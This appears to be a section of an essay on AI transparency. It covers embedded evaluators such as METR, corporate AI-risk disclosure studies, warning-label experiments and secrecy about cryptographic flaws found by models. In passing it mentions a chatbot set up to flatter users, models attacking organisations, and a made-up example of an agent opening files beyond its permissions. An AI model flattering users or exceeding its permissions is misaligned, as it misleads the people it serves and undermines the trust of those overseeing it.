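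METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This improves on ordinary secrecy because readers know that something is hidden and which conclusion depends on it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so.

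OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A company can abuse such terms by agreeing on a scope that leaves out its weakest area, or by asking for long delays. A report that comes out three months late may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

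Not everyone thinks such arrangements are effective. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

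METR's record answers part of this, because it has publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning more than once. In May, METR (2026) objected that the company's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. An evaluator trying to protect the company would not have written that. But Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal authority, whereas METR has only an agreement. Ending the arrangement after a bad report would damage Anthropic's reputation, and at present that risk is most of what protects METR.

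Access also does not replace tests that other people can repeat. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point about the METR arrangement.

### How much companies disclose now

Companies averaged 40 out of 100 on the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but their scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But the example may not persuade OpenAI, because IBM sells mainly to other companies, which tend to ask for such documents, and is not competing to build the most powerful model. The index also measures only whether a company has published something, not whether anyone can understand it.

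Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond AI developers to the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 annual reports and other documents, and used a language model, with human checks, to find every passage in which a company acknowledged one of 24 risks from AI. A passage counted even if the company described no response to the risk.

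Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%, plus or minus eight points, which implies about 65% for the smaller 900. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a cement maker, for example, may have little to report. But even when a panel of 272 experts considered an industry extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that industry usually didn't mention it.

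The sample of the 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination by AI systems, and two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 mentioned competition between developers at the expense of safety, which the experts ranked among the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues found no sign that companies mentioned the more severe of the 24 risks more often.

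The study omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which write about misalignment at length, because neither was a listed company. Most of the documents also date from before models attacked real organisations in July 2026, so a repeat might find more than two in 13.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks and to say which measures address which risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 describe some measure, but rarely in enough detail to match it to a risk. The researchers cite climate reporting as evidence that such rules can change what companies do. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. However, misalignment has no unit of measurement equivalent to tonnes of emissions.

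### Labels and disclaimers

Most people will never read a system card or an annual report. They instead see a line under the chat window, such as "AI can make mistakes", and two experiments in 2026 tested whether such lines help.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some people saw no banner, and others saw one of three throughout the conversation. The plainest stated that the chatbot was AI, the next added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the last added that this harms relationships.

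The plain label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these labels were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no label.

Ibrahim and colleagues set a good example by deciding before testing that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter. By that standard, only some of the null results are firm. The strongest label's effect on willingness to make amends was almost certainly too small to matter. Its effect on people's belief that they were right could have been as large as 0.20 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible.

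Zhou and colleagues showed 500 people chatbot answers about health. Beforehand, each person saw either the usual "AI can make mistakes" line or a series of cards that explained particular risks with examples. People who saw the cards trusted AI less for health information (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how a language model produces its errors made no clear difference.

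The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Their average confidence was slightly lower, 3.85 against 3.97, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who have just learned about a danger might reasonably feel less sure, so this may not be a failure. Nobody measured whether their decisions improved. The participants were also paid to go through the cards one at a time, with a five-second delay on each, and few customers would do that at home.

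Together, the two experiments suggest that a general disclaimer protects the company more than the customer, though neither tested a company's claim about its own product. A specific warning can change what people think of a chatbot, but changing what they do probably requires changing the chatbot, which Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend. Detailed disclosure is therefore most likely to help when it reaches people whose job is to act on it, such as regulators, insurers and corporate buyers.

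### When secrecy is justified

Some facts should stay secret for a time, and it is difficult to withhold them without adding confusion. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and wrote that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

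The statement followed a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack against the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography already in use, but did not make clear whether it meant Monday's research. It urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, but the NSA and two other agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat" in a statement. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

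On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Monday's research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms. His agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, so the confirmation was not wholly independent, though a foreign government agency has no obvious reason to flatter two American companies.

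Withholding the method is easy to defend, but withholding the names of the algorithms is less clearly justified, since system owners would like to know whether they are exposed. Still, an attacker who knew the names would know where to look, and with a strong model might need little more. The companies also told owners to move to the newer standards, and that advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak.

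One sentence on Wednesday would have clarified whether that day's warning concerned Monday's research. Withholding the answer protected nobody, because it would not have helped an attacker. The government was involved in the timing, so the companies may not have chosen the delay.

The phrase "immediate threat" is still vague, and the dates attached to it are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Whitehouse's agency kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030, for the highest-priority systems. Both dates are compatible with "not immediate", but they suggest different levels of worry. The companies' early move is also costly, so it is better evidence than the warning itself that they believe the warning.

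Anthropic's earlier conduct suggests that it was not using secrecy just to sound impressive. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* gave details of two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. It is defensible to publish harmless findings and withhold harmful ones, and outsiders can check whether a company follows that rule.

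The joint statement had no end date. The companies could have promised to publish the methods once most systems have moved, or on a fixed date unless the government objects. They could also have published hashes of their results, as Anthropic did with the software flaws that Mythos found, so that they could later prove what they had in December 2026.

### Two claims rewritten

Suppose a company advertises that its agent "can do a full day of software work on its own". A customer might take this to mean that it usually can, or that it once did. The figures in this version are invented:

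> Version 3.1 of our agent finished 31 of 60 programming tasks that each take an experienced engineer six to ten hours. It had the tools that customers get and no human help. We ran each task once, on 3 November. A task counted as finished if the code passed tests that the agent could not see. The engineers who maintain the software would have accepted 19 of the 31 results unchanged.

Readers can now work out that the success rate is about half, probably between 39% and 64%, and that the agent produced ready-to-use work on fewer than a third of the tasks. A rival could run the same tasks. The company could still have picked tasks that suit its agent, so it should say who chose them.

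The same company might describe the risk that its agent will exceed its permissions as "low". A checkable version would be:

> In 2,000 simulated office tasks, the agent went beyond its permissions three times, each time by opening a file it had no right to read. For tasks like these, we are 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 200. We did not test what happens when a user tries to mislead the agent. We will publish the rate in real use every month and withdraw the agent if that rate exceeds one in 200. An outside evaluator read the transcripts and may publish its own account.

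This wording is less reassuring than "low", and a marketing department would object to the word "withdraw". It is also much longer, mostly because it states the conditions, but a headline could fairly read "Three violations in 2,000 tests".

### What critics and journalists can do

Critics can follow most of the same practices with little effort. Someone who reports that a chatbot failed a puzzle can give the model, the date, the exact prompt and the number of attempts. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can explain what the number covers and how they arrived at it. A campaigner who learns that a favourite statistic is wrong should correct it where they used it, even if the true figure supports the cause nearly as well.

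The most useful question a journalist can ask about a percentage is often what it is a percentage of. The next questions are how many attempts were made, under what conditions, and who outside the company has checked the result. If a company will not answer, the journalist can say so next to the claim, so that readers know an answer exists and the company chose not to give it.

Journalists can also supply some of the feedback that made the laboratory players less trusting. A newspaper could return to each major claim a year later, whether it came from a developer or a critic, and report what had happened. That would give readers a reason to treat the next claim differently. Todd's scoring of AI forecasts, including his own, is a good model.
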